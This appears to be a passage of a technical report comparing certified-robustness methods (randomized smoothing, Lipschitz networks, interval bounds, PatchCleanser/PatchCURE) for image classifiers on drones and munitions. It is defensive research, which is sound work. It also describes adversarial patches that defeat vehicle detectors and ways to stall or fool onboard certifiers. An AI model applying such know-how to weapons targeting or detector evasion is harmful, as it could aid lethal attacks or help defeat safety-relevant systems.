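The reported accuracy is the best in the comparison at every radius on CIFAR-10, and the best or second best on ImageNet. This high accuracy is also the reason to doubt the method. Lin and colleagues used networks trained without noise. They present this as an advantage because users could then certify any existing model. The following figures are for σ = 0.5.

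| | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 real votes | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet, 100,000 real votes | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% |

Both rows for each dataset concern networks trained without noise, and both methods are meant to bound the same quantity, p. Voting measures p directly. On CIFAR-10, voting proved a majority for the correct class on 8.4% of images, while the formula gives one on 85.4%. So on at least 77% of the test images, the formula gives the correct class a majority that 100,000 votes did not confirm. Too few votes can't explain this, because 100,000 are enough to confirm any majority above about 50.5%.

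The conflict is clearer at larger radii. A radius of 1.0 with σ = 0.5 requires a top-class probability of at least 97.7%. The formula gives the correct class a probability that high on 75.2% of images. Even if those images include all of the 8.4%, the others make up two-thirds of the test set, and on them the votes give the correct class a probability of about half or less.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that a class with less than half of the votes can still have a certified radius if the runner-up is far enough behind. So the smoothed classifier's accuracy could be somewhat higher than 8.4%. But this doesn't fix the formula, because it uses the radius rule that requires a majority and its result implies that there is one.

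The straight-line assumption is the likely cause. Lin and colleagues justify it for noise of small total size, but with σ = 0.5, the noise has an ℓ2 size of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 194 on an ImageNet image. A network trained on clean images doesn't respond linearly to changes that large. The noisy images are close to static, and the network often gives them all the same few labels. The linear model cannot capture this, because its average scores under noise always equal the clean image's scores. The method therefore tends to return the ordinary network's label, and its 85.4% at radius zero is close to a measure of ordinary accuracy.

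Linearising a network is a reasonable way to estimate how often random noise leaves a label unchanged. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) does this with a formula that is exact for linear models and approximate for others. A certificate also needs a bound on the approximation error.

Lin and colleagues prove an error bound for a different step, the replacement of the Gaussian scores, once converted into probabilities, with a Dirichlet distribution. The theorem bounds the distance between the two distributions but doesn't address whether the Gaussian scores describe the real network under noise. The appendix derives those scores from the straight-line assumption without bounding the error that assumption introduces. Even for the Dirichlet step, the theorem requires the variance of the scores to be small, and the method never subtracts the error from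 this step from its estimate of p. The proof also uses a different rule from the algorithm's to choose the Dirichlet parameters.

Another experiment in the appendix supports the same conclusion. When Lin and colleagues trained the network on noisy images, their method's certified accuracy fell modestly. They attribute this to a wider spread of scores, which makes the approximation less accurate. But when certified accuracy was measured with real votes, the same kind of training raised it from 8.4% to 63.4%. A designer who used the formula to choose between the two networks would therefore pick the one whose smoothed classifier fails on almost every image.

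The certificate does not apply to the linear model either. The smoothing proof needs the same base classifier at the original image and at the attacked one, but Laplace-Bridged Smoothing builds a new linear model for every image, so an attacker who changes the image also changes the model. The radius describes an approximation at one point and guarantees nothing about the smoothed classifier, or about the ordinary network whose label the drone would act on. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually lose almost all their accuracy to attacks of size 0.5, the radius at which the formula certifies 81.1% of images.

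### Using a surrogate to save votes

A surrogate can still save time on board if the certificate is based on real votes. Standard certification uses about 100 passes to guess the top class before it starts counting votes. RRISE's surrogate could make that guess in one pass. The guarantee would be unaffected, since the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for any class chosen before the count begins.

For a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the shortest possible check would take 41 passes instead of 140. ResNet-50 on an Orin NX with half its capacity free would finish in about 50 milliseconds instead of 170. The surrogate could also flag frames that are unlikely to be certified, so the drone doesn't waste votes on them. An attacker who fooled the surrogate could make the drone count votes for the wrong class or skip a frame, and so lose a certificate it should have had. The chance of a false certificate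 would stay at 0.1% for every image, attacked or not.

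## The case for networks that certify in a single pass

Designers can avoid both repeated passes and unproven estimates by building a network whose output cannot change much when its input changes slightly. Brau and colleagues argue that such a network certifies its own answers in one pass, the least computation of any known method. The certificates are also deterministic, and the drone doesn't need to generate noise or count votes.

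Designers limit the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most a network can magnify a change in its input. If L is 1, any attack that changes an image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 moves the network's list of class scores by at most 0.2.

### From a gap in scores to a radius

A classifier's label changes only when another class overtakes the one with the top score. Suppose the gap between the two highest scores is M. The shortest way to close it is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the runner-up by M/2, which moves the list of scores by √((M/2)² + (M/2)²), or M/√2. An attack of size d moves the list by at most L × d. The label therefore stays the same for every attack smaller than

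R = M / (√2 × L)

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives a score of 0.71 to "truck", 0.37 to "tank" and less to everything else. The gap is 0.34, so the certified radius is 0.34 / 1.414, or 0.24. The drone has already computed the scores to classify the image, so the certificate takes only one more subtraction and one division.

Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a Lipschitz-bounded network has this same radius of 0.24. On that image, an ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a gap of 10.2, about 30 times the bounded network's gap, yet an attack of size 0.07 closes it. A wide gap is therefore evidence of robustness only if L is known and small.

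Ordinary convolutional networks have a Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a quick upper bound, but it is usually far too high. If each of 56 layers could magnify a change by a factor of 1.5, the bound would be about seven billion, and every certified radius would be close to zero.

Randomized smoothing works on the same principle. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the top class's probability gives a score with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. But the device has to estimate that probability by counting the base classifier's votes on many noisy copies of the input, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network computes its scores in a single pass.

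### What the layers cost on board

Most designs give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the layers' constants is also 1. ReLU units already meet this condition. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix meets it if the matrix never lengthens a vector. Designers prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length, because a layer that shrinks its input also shrinks the gaps between scores.

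Training has to widen those gaps, since a network can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and still certify only radii close to zero. The usual method is to penalise the network whenever the correct class leads by less than √2 times the radius the designers want. They therefore have to choose a radius before training, much as designers of a smoothed classifier choose σ.

How much work remains for the drone depends on the way the designers enforce the limit:

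| Type of layer | Examples | Work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Weights computed once and stored | Most dense layers, AOL, BCOP, LipKernel | The same as an ordinary layer |
| Convolution in the frequency domain | Cayley, LOT, BRO | A Fourier transform and its inverse at every layer |
| Series recomputed on each input | SOC | 6 to 12 convolutions per layer |
| Residual layers that use each weight matrix twice | CPL, SLL | Two convolutions per layer |

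In the first type, a formula turns freely trained numbers into weights that stay within the limit. After training, engineers can run the formula one last time and save the weights, so the drone carries a network that looks like an ordinary one.

Cayley, LOT and BRO layers use a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. A convolution then becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and limiting how much each matrix can amplify a change limits the whole layer. Engineers can store the matrices, but on a grid of 32 by 32 positions they hold about 114 times as many numbers as an ordinary 3 by 3 kernel. Converting them back into an image kernel doesn't save memory, because the kernel would be as large as the image.

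*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that produces small, ordinary kernels directly. The paper reports that its networks run orders of magnitude faster than those with Fourier layers, and recommends the method for real-time control of robots and vehicles.

SOC layers are the worst match for a small processor. They build an orthogonal convolution from a series of repeated convolutions, which can't be computed in advance because it has to run on each new image. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) puts the length of the series at 6 to 12 convolutions. A network made of these layers still certifies in a single pass, but that pass takes several times as long as usual.

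Newer designs avoid the problem by dropping convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it merely shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. Each block of their network therefore multiplies the features at every position by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, and multiplies by a second matrix. It then takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the results. Only the shifts move information between positions, and without them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

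These operations suit low-power chips much better than Fourier transforms do. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in 16-bit arithmetic. BRONet, a network of BRO layers, instead needs complex numbers, which take more memory and don't run well on low-precision hardware.

Single-pass certification mostly does not work for transformers. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so no constant limits how much they can magnify a change. Researchers have built substitutes that do have a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

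### Measured times

Araujo and colleagues ran their largest network on the whole Tiny ImageNet validation set in 8 seconds, using four graphics cards. The set has 10,000 images, so each took about 3 milliseconds of one card's time, including the certificate. A competing method took 41 minutes, or about a second of card time per image. It is slower because it leaves the network unconstrained in training and computes a new bound around each image, though that bound can be tighter.

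How single-pass networks compare with smoothing depends on what the drone has to certify. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The tests used street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and an A100 graphics card. The last column gives the share of pixels that are both correct and certified.

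| Attack size | Method | Passes | Time per image | Certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.8% |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 60 | 59.8 s | 53.5% |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 80 | 62.1 s | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 60 | 60.3 s | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 120 | 63.3 s | 84.8% |

Smoothing took about a minute to match the Lipschitz network, about 600 times as long as the network itself took, but passes through the model account for only a small part of that time. Doubling them from 60 to 120 added three seconds. Most of the minute was evidently spent on statistical tests for a million pixels, which a drone that labels one object would not have to run. For such a drone, the number of passes is a better guide to how much longer smoothing would take than the factor of 600.

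A second experiment gives a fairer comparison because both methods certified the same Lipschitz network, on pet photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 passes to beat the Lipschitz bound and took about 2,000 times as long. But Massena and colleagues concede that smoothing gives better results when plenty of computing power is available, partly because it works with more accurate networks.

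The paper describes its method as compatible with real-time use, but that applies to the A100. On an Orin NX, which is roughly 20 times slower, the same image would take about two seconds. Video would require a smaller image or network.

### Are certified networks larger?

Limiting L does not in itself add parameters, although the usual complaint about these networks is that they need far more than ordinary ones. Massena and colleagues trained the same segmentation design with and without the limit. With it, pixel accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 92.1%, but the average overlap between predicted and true regions, a stricter measure, fell from 64.6% to 51.8%. Even then, the constrained network's gaps were too narrow for useful certificates, so the researchers had to give up more accuracy to widen them.

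Designers add parameters to recover some of that accuracy. The following CIFAR-10 results come from Hu and colleagues. Lipschitz researchers usually report results at radii of 36/255 (0.14) and 108/255 (0.42). "Generated images" are extra training pictures from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Plain accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT-20 | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
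| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, medium | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRO, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, medium, generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, large, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised certified accuracy by two points at radius 0.14 but lowered it by more than two at 0.42, because the bigger network overfitted its 50,000 training images. Adding generated images helped much more, raising the medium network's certified accuracy by 6 points at the smaller radius and almost 12 at the larger. A drone programme should therefore try more training data before a larger network, since extra data adds no computing on board.

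Even the small LipNeXt is large for its task. ResNet-110, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, has 1.7 million parameters and an accuracy of about 94%. LipNeXt applies each of its block matrices at every position of a grid over the image. If the grid is 16 by 16, one pass takes about 17 billion multiplications, about as many as ResNet-50 needs for four passes on a much larger photograph. In 8-bit arithmetic, an Orin NX with half its capacity free could still finish a pass in the time of one video frame. A Skynode S would process about 14 images a second.

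The gap is wider on ImageNet. The first two networks in the table are ordinary, and MobileNetV2 is a 2018 Google design for phones. The Lipschitz results again come from Hu and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Memory for 16-bit weights | Plain accuracy | Certified at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.4 million | 7 MB | 72% | no certificate |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 50 MB | 76% | no certificate |
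| LiResNet | 51 million | 100 MB | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 170 MB | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 2.1 GB | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 4.3 GB | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The largest network has about 600 times as many parameters as MobileNetV2 and is 15 points less accurate. It would not fit in a Skynode S's 4 gigabytes of memory. An AGX Orin could hold it, but would need 21 milliseconds just to read the weights from memory, nearly two-thirds of the time available for one video frame.

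Most of that size is unnecessary at the small radius, where BRONet certifies only half a percentage point fewer images with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Size matters more at radius 1.0, where the 2-billion-parameter design certified 22.4% of images, with a plain accuracy of 41.0%, and LiResNet certified 14.2%. The radius 1.0 results come from different networks than those in the table, because a network trained for one radius does poorly at another.

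At ImageNet scale, the single pass also loses much of its advantage over smoothing. On a 14-by-14 grid, which is common for images of this size, one pass of the largest LipNeXt would take about as much computation as 100 passes of ResNet-50. With noise of σ = 0.25, smoothing can certify a radius of 0.14 from 100 passes if about 86 agree. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, but used 100,000 passes per image. At radius 1.0, the best sampling method in Lin and colleagues' comparison certified 50%, more than twice LipNeXt's share.

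A single pass takes the same time on every image, whereas a smoothing vote that stops early may take longer on a difficult one. This is a more practical advantage than the one Hu and colleagues raise, that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses. Their standard seems too strict for choosing between these two methods, since their own network mislabels 43% of photographs.

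The gap between single-pass networks and sampling is much smaller on small images. The small LipNeXt certified 45.9% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.42, and the sampling that Bhardwaj and colleagues used for comparison certified 42.7% at radius 0.5. A weapon that has to distinguish a few vehicle types in a small cropped image probably faces a task closer to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet. When Hu and colleagues trained on 400 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, a version with about 64 million parameters certified 22.9% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 30.0% for a version with 16 times as many parameters.

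### Why a smooth network may need more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) offer a theoretical reason for the extra size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. A network can memorise n training examples with roughly n parameters, but it may have to change its scores very steeply between neighbouring examples. To fit them smoothly, it needs roughly n × d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. With p parameters, the Lipschitz constant is at least about

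√(n × d / p)

The proof assumes that the training labels contain some noise and that the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow. It also makes assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so the law suggests about 150 million parameters if its constant is near 1. The networks in the CIFAR-10 table have from about a tenth to three times that many. For ImageNet, the law suggests about 190 billion parameters, roughly 100 times as many as the largest LipNeXt has.

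A useful certified network could be smaller than these numbers imply, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. A network can also stay smooth with fewer parameters by failing to fit some of its training examples, and low accuracy on ImageNet would be the expected result. Still, the law suggests that shrinking a certified network to fit a small chip will reduce accuracy more than shrinking an ordinary one.

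### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation also certifies in about one pass, but for ℓ∞ radii. It starts with a range for every pixel, described by a centre c and a half-width r. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into

new centre = W × c + b

new half-width = |W| × r

where |W| is the matrix with all its minus signs removed. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. If the lowest possible score of the top class is still above the highest possible score of every other class after the last layer, the label is certified. Each layer takes two matrix products instead of one, and an ordinary accelerator can run both. The drone may also need a normal pass to get the label when the check fails.

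The bounds are loose because the method treats every range as independent. Suppose two pixel values, x and y, can each vary by 0.1. One neuron computes x + y and another computes x − y, so each output can vary by 0.2. If the next neuron adds the two, the method calculates that its output can vary by 0.4. But the sum is 2x, which can vary by only 0.2. The method repeats this overestimate at every layer of a deep network, so the ranges soon become too wide to certify anything unless training has kept them narrow.

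Such training works mainly on small networks, often with seven layers. In *CTBench* (2025), Mao, Balauca and Vechev's benchmark for certified training, the best networks certified roughly 35% of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker could change every pixel value by 8 brightness steps. Their accuracy on unaltered images was a little over 50%. With 2 brightness steps, the best certified accuracy was just under two-thirds, but that figure depends on running a formal verifier after training, which a drone could not do in flight.

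An attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, far larger than any radius in the LipNeXt results. But an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 covers a change of 36 steps to a single value, which the interval certificate does not. The certified accuracies of the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

### Certifying more than a label

A Lipschitz bound can also cover outputs that a vote handles badly. The segmentation networks of Massena and colleagues give every pixel its own radius, but the limit on an attack's size applies to the whole image. To find the most pixels an attack could change, the method sorts them from least to most robust and adds up the squares of their radii until the total reaches the square of the attack size. If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, an attack of size 0.1 could change at most 100 of them. The calculation takes much less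 time than the network's pass and doesn't require correct labels, so a drone could use it in flight to check that most of a vehicle's outline would survive an attack.

Small objects get much less protection than the totals suggest. For the class "person" in street scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 47% without an attack. The guaranteed minimum was 32% for an attack of size 0.01 and 4% for one of size 0.1, even though the method still certified 82% of all pixels at the larger size. Roads and buildings fill most of a street scene, and an attacker can direct the whole attack at the few pixels that show a person. The same would apply to a distant vehicle in a drone's camera image.

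### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

The certificate depends on an accurate value of L in the formula. Many programs estimate L with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's matrix and measures how much the vector stretches. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found worse problems in the code behind a well-known method for training certifiable networks. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58, but they found successful attacks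 within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. Another bug made the program certify an answer at any radius if all class scores were equal. An attacker who knows the network can search for an input that produces equal scores.

Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The certifier computes a separate bound for each pair of classes once, on the ground, using a method that approaches L from above. For each image, the second stage only checks that the top class leads every other class by more than the radius times the bound for that pair.

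The second stage takes about 8 milliseconds per answer on a 2021 laptop, regardless of the network's size. This time excludes running the network but includes reading its scores from text and calculating with exact fractions instead of ordinary computer arithmetic. The comparison needs only a few dozen operations for ten classes, so it would add almost no computation to the network's pass on onboard hardware.

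| Images | Time to compute the bounds | Plain accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 17 minutes | 98.4% | 95.4% at 0.3 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 20 minutes | 89.1% | 79.5% at 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 hours | 57.7% | 36.0% at 0.14 |

The proof lowers certified accuracy very little. On all three image sets, the result was within about a quarter of a percentage point of the unverified program's estimate for the same network. The CIFAR-10 figure is low because the certifier accepts only networks made of dense layers and ReLU units. The CIFAR-10 network has about 1.8 million weights, so it would fit on any of the drones' computers, but it certifies only half as many images as the small LipNeXt at the same radius.

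The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but a drone's processor rounds at every step. Small errors in the weights are manageable. If rounding let each of LipNeXt's 64 block matrices stretch a vector by 0.1% too much, L would rise to about 1.07 and every radius would shrink by 6%. Rounding the signals between layers is harder to account for, because a tiny change in the input can push a value from one 8-bit level to the next, and no Lipschitz constant limits a jump. Engineers would have to calculate the largest total rounding error and subtract it from the gap between the scores before computing the radius.

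## The case for spending the on-board budget on other defences

Anyone who proposes certifying on board assumes the certificate is worth its computing time. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". One of the four authors works at DST Group, the Australian military's research agency. Their argument matters for a drone or munition because the extra passes take time and power that a designer could use for something else.

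### What a certificate tells the drone

In flight, a certified radius is only a minimum distance to the nearest image that the model would label differently. Researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but Cullen and colleagues point out that this holds only if the image is clean and its label is right, which a drone cannot verify. If an attacker has already changed the label, the nearest image with a different label may be one that the model labels correctly.

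A classifier could ignore its input and pick the same class 75% of the time. With noise of σ = 0.5, smoothing would still give every image a certified radius of about 0.34, although the classifier recognises nothing.

They conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives a drone, or any other user, reliable information to act on. That is slightly overstated, because a certificate does show that no attack smaller than its radius has changed the label. The value of the extra passes therefore depends on whether a real enemy would keep to such small changes.

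Certificates can also help an attacker, since each radius marks out a region the attacker can skip when searching for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues advise giving only trusted users access to certificates. That is hard to guarantee for a munition that may land intact in enemy territory with its certifier on board.

They also complain that researchers rarely compare how much computing different kinds of certificate need. They credit smoothing with passes that are easy to divide among many graphics cards. This helps at a test site, but a small drone usually has only one processor for the job.

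### How large a change the radii cover

An ℓ2 radius of 1.0, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by only about two-thirds of a brightness step. Dimming a mid-grey scene by 1% changes every value by about 1.3 steps, twice as much.

Camouflage changes an image far more than a certified radius covers. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed paper sheets of 1,189 by 841 millimetres on car roofs and filmed them from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The table compares two kinds of camouflage with a certified radius, assuming a drone crops its picture so that a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills the width of a 224 by 224 image.

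| Change to the car | Pixels affected | ℓ2 size if every value moves by a quarter of the scale | Change per value that a radius of 1.0 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sheet on the roof | about 2,500 | 22 | 3 brightness steps |
| Paint or netting over the whole car | about 20,000 | 61 | 1 brightness step |

More passes would not close this gap. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation (σ) of about 5.7 to certify a radius of 22. That is almost six times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything through it.

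An enemy who broke into the drone's software could alter the camera image by amounts small enough for a certificate to cover, but would have little reason to keep the changes that small unless an operator was watching the same video. Cullen and colleagues add that even changes too small for a person to notice can exceed the radii that can be certified today.

### What else the computing could buy

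Checking a radius of 0.5 takes at least 40 votes and often hundreds, which is more than an Orin NX with half its capacity free can run in one video frame.

Some of that time could go to running a larger ordinary model, which would make fewer mistakes. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ResNet-50 labelled 80.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly and a standard vision transformer 83.7%, with the transformer running at about two-thirds of ResNet-50's speed on a workstation graphics card. On the Hailo-8 chip, the transformer takes about eight times as long as ResNet-50. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 lowers accuracy, to only 57% for the smoothed ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues tested. But a larger model is not necessarily harder to fool, and neither the ordinary ResNet-50 nor the transformer has any guarantee against patches.

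Doubling an image's width and height in pixels roughly quadruples the work of a convolutional network, which adds about as much computation as three extra passes at the original resolution. If the camera can supply the detail, a vehicle twice as far away then covers the same number of pixels.

A few passes through a model may be better used on a second sensor than on certification. Savva and colleagues made detection more accurate by adding an infrared detector, and an attacker would have to fool both the infrared and the visible-light camera. A pattern printed in coloured ink may not show up in infrared, although some military netting is also designed to hide heat.

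Extra frames help less if the camouflage appears in all of them. Woo and Lee recorded 5,225 frames of cars on a street, some of them moving, in sun and shade. Sheets on the roof cut the detector's average confidence to 20–34% of its normal level, and strips of paper around the car cut it to 43–75%. Woo and Lee suggest checking whether detections stay consistent from frame to frame but did not test this. A munition closing in on its target sees it from a changing distance and angle, so comparing its frames might help more than comparing frames taken from a fixed height.

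### Training on patched images

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, but it adds no forward passes through the network in flight. It can be hard to get right with little data. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried it on a detector that already recognised cars, with 780 training images from a camera above a street. The training was unstable and gave poor results.

The alternative, ARMOR, uses random patches instead of carefully optimised ones. After ordinary training on the street images, it blacks out everything except the cars and pastes a square of random pixels onto each car. This trains the detector to rely on the car rather than the background, and to detect cars that are partly hidden. But the detector also starts to classify anything that isn't black as a car, so a last round of training mixes the original backgrounds back in.

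The table gives the detector's average confidence that a car is present. Detectors usually report an object when this exceeds 0.5.

| Test | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, digital patch made for the original detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, digital patch made for the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street, printed patch on the roof | 0.38 | 0.75 |
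| Drone over a car park, digital patch made for the detector under test | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Small detector, digital patch made for a larger one | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Toy cars with motion blur, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Toy cars with motion blur, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The small detector has 3 million parameters and takes up 5 megabytes, so it would fit on any of the drone boards. With ordinary training, it resisted the patch better than the large detector, which has more than 60 million parameters. That is probably because the attackers had designed the patch for the large detector, but the result still shows that size alone does not protect a detector.

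Wang and colleagues also tested a form of randomized smoothing for detectors. Its average confidence was only 0.46 even with a random roof patch. That fell to 0.31 against the patch made for the original detector, and to 0.30 or less against one made for the street-trained detector that the smoothing was built on. They call smoothing impractical because it needs thousands of passes per frame. The comparison is a little unfair, since the method is meant to certify detections against small changes to the whole image, not patches. But an enemy can print patches, and a well-trained detector resisted them better in a single pass.

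ARMOR can still fail. Its results varied widely around the average of 0.62, so the detector would have missed some cars. When Wang and colleagues varied the attack, the best version lowered the average to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. The street test set had only 63 images, and the targets were civilian cars without netting or military paint.

### A certificate against patches

The objection about tiny radii doesn't apply to certificates that cover a patch, an area of limited size that the attacker can fill with anything and place anywhere. The best-known method is PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which is designed to work with any image classifier. It hides parts of the image behind blank squares, called masks, and compares the labels the classifier gives the masked versions.

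The masks must be large enough and close enough together that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32 by 32 pixel patch, which covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image, the masks in a 6 by 6 grid must start 33 pixels apart and be 64 pixels wide.

The method, called double masking, then works as follows:

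1. Apply each of the 36 masks in turn and run the classifier on each masked image. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, find the most common label. For every mask that gave a different one, add each of the masks again as a second mask and run the classifier on the results.
3. If all the two-mask images for one of these masks give the same label as that mask gave alone, return that label.
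4. If none of them passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

The guarantee holds for any clean image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, one of the masks hides the patch completely and gives the right label, so the labels in step 1 cannot all agree on a wrong one. A mask that leaves the patch visible may give a wrong label, but that label fails step 3 because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the right label. If the most common label is wrong, the label from the mask that hides the patch differs from it. All of that mask's two-mask images give the right label, so the method returns the right label.

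Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, work out the number of passes for 36 masks. There are 630 pairs of different masks, and the 36 single masks bring the total to 666. Certification needs all 666. Prediction needs between 36 and 666, depending on how many masks disagree. At the speeds estimated for ResNet-50, with half of each processor free, the times would be:

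| Task | Passes | Orin NX | Skynode S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, all masks agree | 36 | 43 ms | 0.6 s |
| Prediction, worst case | 666 | 0.8 s | 11 s |
| Certification | 666 | 0.8 s | 11 s |

A clean image usually needs only the first 36 passes. But an attacker can slow the drone's image processing by making the model's predictions differ across many masks, so designers have to plan for the worst case.

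Certification also requires the correct label, so it should be done at the test site, while the drone would run double masking for protection. Xiang and colleagues state that they don't aim to guarantee correct predictions on individual images in the field.

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certified 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. It is far more accurate than smoothed classifiers because the network doesn't have to classify noisy images.

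### Bringing the cost down to one pass

Before PatchCleanser, the usual approach was de-randomized smoothing, which classifies one narrow strip of the image at a time and takes a majority vote. If the strips are 19 pixels wide and one starts at each of the 224 columns, a 32-pixel patch can touch at most 50 of them. Each affected strip can switch its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, narrowing the lead by two, so the patch cannot overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. The method gave a deterministic certificate but needed a separate classifier pass for every strip.

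Smoothed vision transformers made this much faster. A transformer divides the image into small squares, called tokens, and can leave out those outside the strip, so each pass handles only a fraction of the image. The faster version also uses fewer strips. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues for PatchCURE, it ran about 14 times as fast as the original method and certified more than twice as many images, but it was still about nine times slower than an undefended transformer.

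PatchCURE reduces the work further by masking partway through the network. In an ordinary transformer, every token can affect every other, so a small patch can corrupt the whole image's features. In PatchCURE's early layers, tokens can affect only others in the same small group. With groups that cover 32 by 32 pixels, a 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most 4 of the 49 groups. The drone would run the early layers once, store the features, apply double masking to them, and rerun only the remaining layers for each mask.

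Designers can choose where to divide the network. If nearly all of it runs before the masking, the repeated part is so small that running it dozens of times hardly slows the model. The results below are for ImageNet, a 2% patch and one workstation graphics card.

| Method | Plain accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
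| PatchCURE, fastest | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, fast, narrower groups | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE, divided three-quarters of the way through | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, most robust | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| Smoothed vision transformer, most robust | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
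| Smoothed vision transformer, faster | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE loses about five points of accuracy and 1% of the speed. Raising certified accuracy from 44% to 62% takes almost 100 times as much computing, so a drone designer would probably choose one of the faster versions. NVIDIA measured 98 passes a second for a similar transformer on the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano. With half of that capacity free, PatchCURE could keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second, provided its special layers run as efficiently on the Orin Nano. Xiang and colleagues leave tests on small onboard devices to future work.

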